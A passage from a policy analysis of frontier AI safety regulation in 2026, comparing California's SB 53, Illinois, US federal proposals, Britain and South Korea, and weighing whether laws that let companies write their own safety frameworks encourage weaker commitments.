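Illinois's recently approved law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which California and New York both dropped. Evaluators must report a company's non-compliance and can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that these rules could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations. That worry is reasonable, because developers already struggle to find qualified evaluators. But an evaluator that faced no consequences could approve a poor safety process to keep a client.

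### The US federal government

Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells national security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers then give the government access to models that meet the test's threshold, for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" first receive them.

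In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside would notice if the threshold were badly chosen. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do well on the tests, but it also prevents them from planning their safeguards around the threshold.

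The government has sometimes gone beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. A company that sees this happen to a competitor may be more willing to join a voluntary scheme.

According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the US government was negotiating with AI companies in early July over voluntary standards for releasing new models. The standards would reportedly include benchmarks, timelines, and rules on who gets access in the United States and abroad. Technology executives signed a self-regulation framework at the end of September, but it is unclear whether it resulted from these talks.

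Members of Congress have proposed two quite different laws. One, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would require developers to publish frameworks, as the state laws do. It would also have independent organisations verify what companies do, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California might have to suspend its rules while it is still learning how to apply them.

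Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, instead wants NIST to write enforceable standards. Under her outline, published in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The government would set the required level of safety, and developers would have to prove they had met it.

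Cantwell's approach would avoid relying on weak company promises, but it needs standards that don't exist yet. NIST would have to set measurable limits itself, but in its latest draft on misuse it dropped even the instruction that developers set their own.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain may develop a standard before deciding whether to make it binding. The AI Security Institute plans to agree on best practice with industry first. Engineers could then test those practices before a standards body turned them into a formal standard. Companies could ignore the standard unless a later law or contract required them to follow it.

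South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble the EU's more than California's, because the law sets the steps rather than relying on a framework that the company publishes.

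### Letting companies write their own rules

The main argument for SB 53's approach is that companies know the technology best. Singer and colleagues point out that lawmakers may fix ineffective rules in place if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Requiring companies to write and disclose their own rules produces evidence in the meantime. A legislature can then see, for instance, which of ten approaches to testing for cyberattacks works best before requiring one.

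This approach also allows faster changes. If a company discovers that one of its tests no longer detects a dangerous ability, it can replace the test that week and publish its reasons within 30 days, whereas changing a statute might take a year.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. But companies that expect to be held to their promises have a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies have filters that each stop 98% of a red team's attacks. One promised in its framework that its filters would stop 99%, and the other promised "appropriate" filters. The filters work equally well, but only the first company has broken its framework, so its lawyers will probably recommend the vaguer wording at the next annual review.

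The low penalties reduce this incentive but also make the law less effective. A company with $12 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 44 minutes. A penalty of that size gives it little financial reason to weaken its promises, but also little reason to delay a profitable model to keep them. Raising the penalty would make companies more likely to follow their frameworks, but also more likely to promise less in them. A higher penalty would therefore work better alongside minimum requirements that companies can't remove.

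A vague company framework weakens enforcement less in the EU than in California. The Commission can still ask whether the company met its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. California's law lists subjects that a framework must cover and bans misleading statements, but otherwise the state can enforce only what the company wrote. However, the Commission needs enough expertise to judge a company's methods, while California can often win a case by showing that the company didn't do what it said.

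None of the three laws in the table lets officials decide in advance whether a particular model may be released. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model. A framework law would have helped only if that company had already promised to hold such a model back.

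Some evidence suggests that the laws have changed companies' frameworks. The laws led OpenAI to address more risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its threshold for severe harm closely follows SB 53 and is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework also covers harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires it.

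OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework separate from its compliance framework for California, and Anthropic did the same with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two documents can put firm but modest commitments in the one the state enforces and more ambitious ones in the other. The law's ban on misleading statements still applies to the second document, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, but a company that openly abandons a voluntary promise has not necessarily misled anyone.

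Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the worry that the law encourages weak promises, but Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and the promise was in its voluntary policy. SaferAI's scores from December 2025 cover twelve frameworks as they stood just before SB 53 took effect. To look for a wider pattern, researchers could score the 2027 versions on the same 65 criteria and see whether firm commitments have become vaguer. Companies the law doesn't cover, such as those with less than $500 million in revenue, could serve as a rough comparison group.
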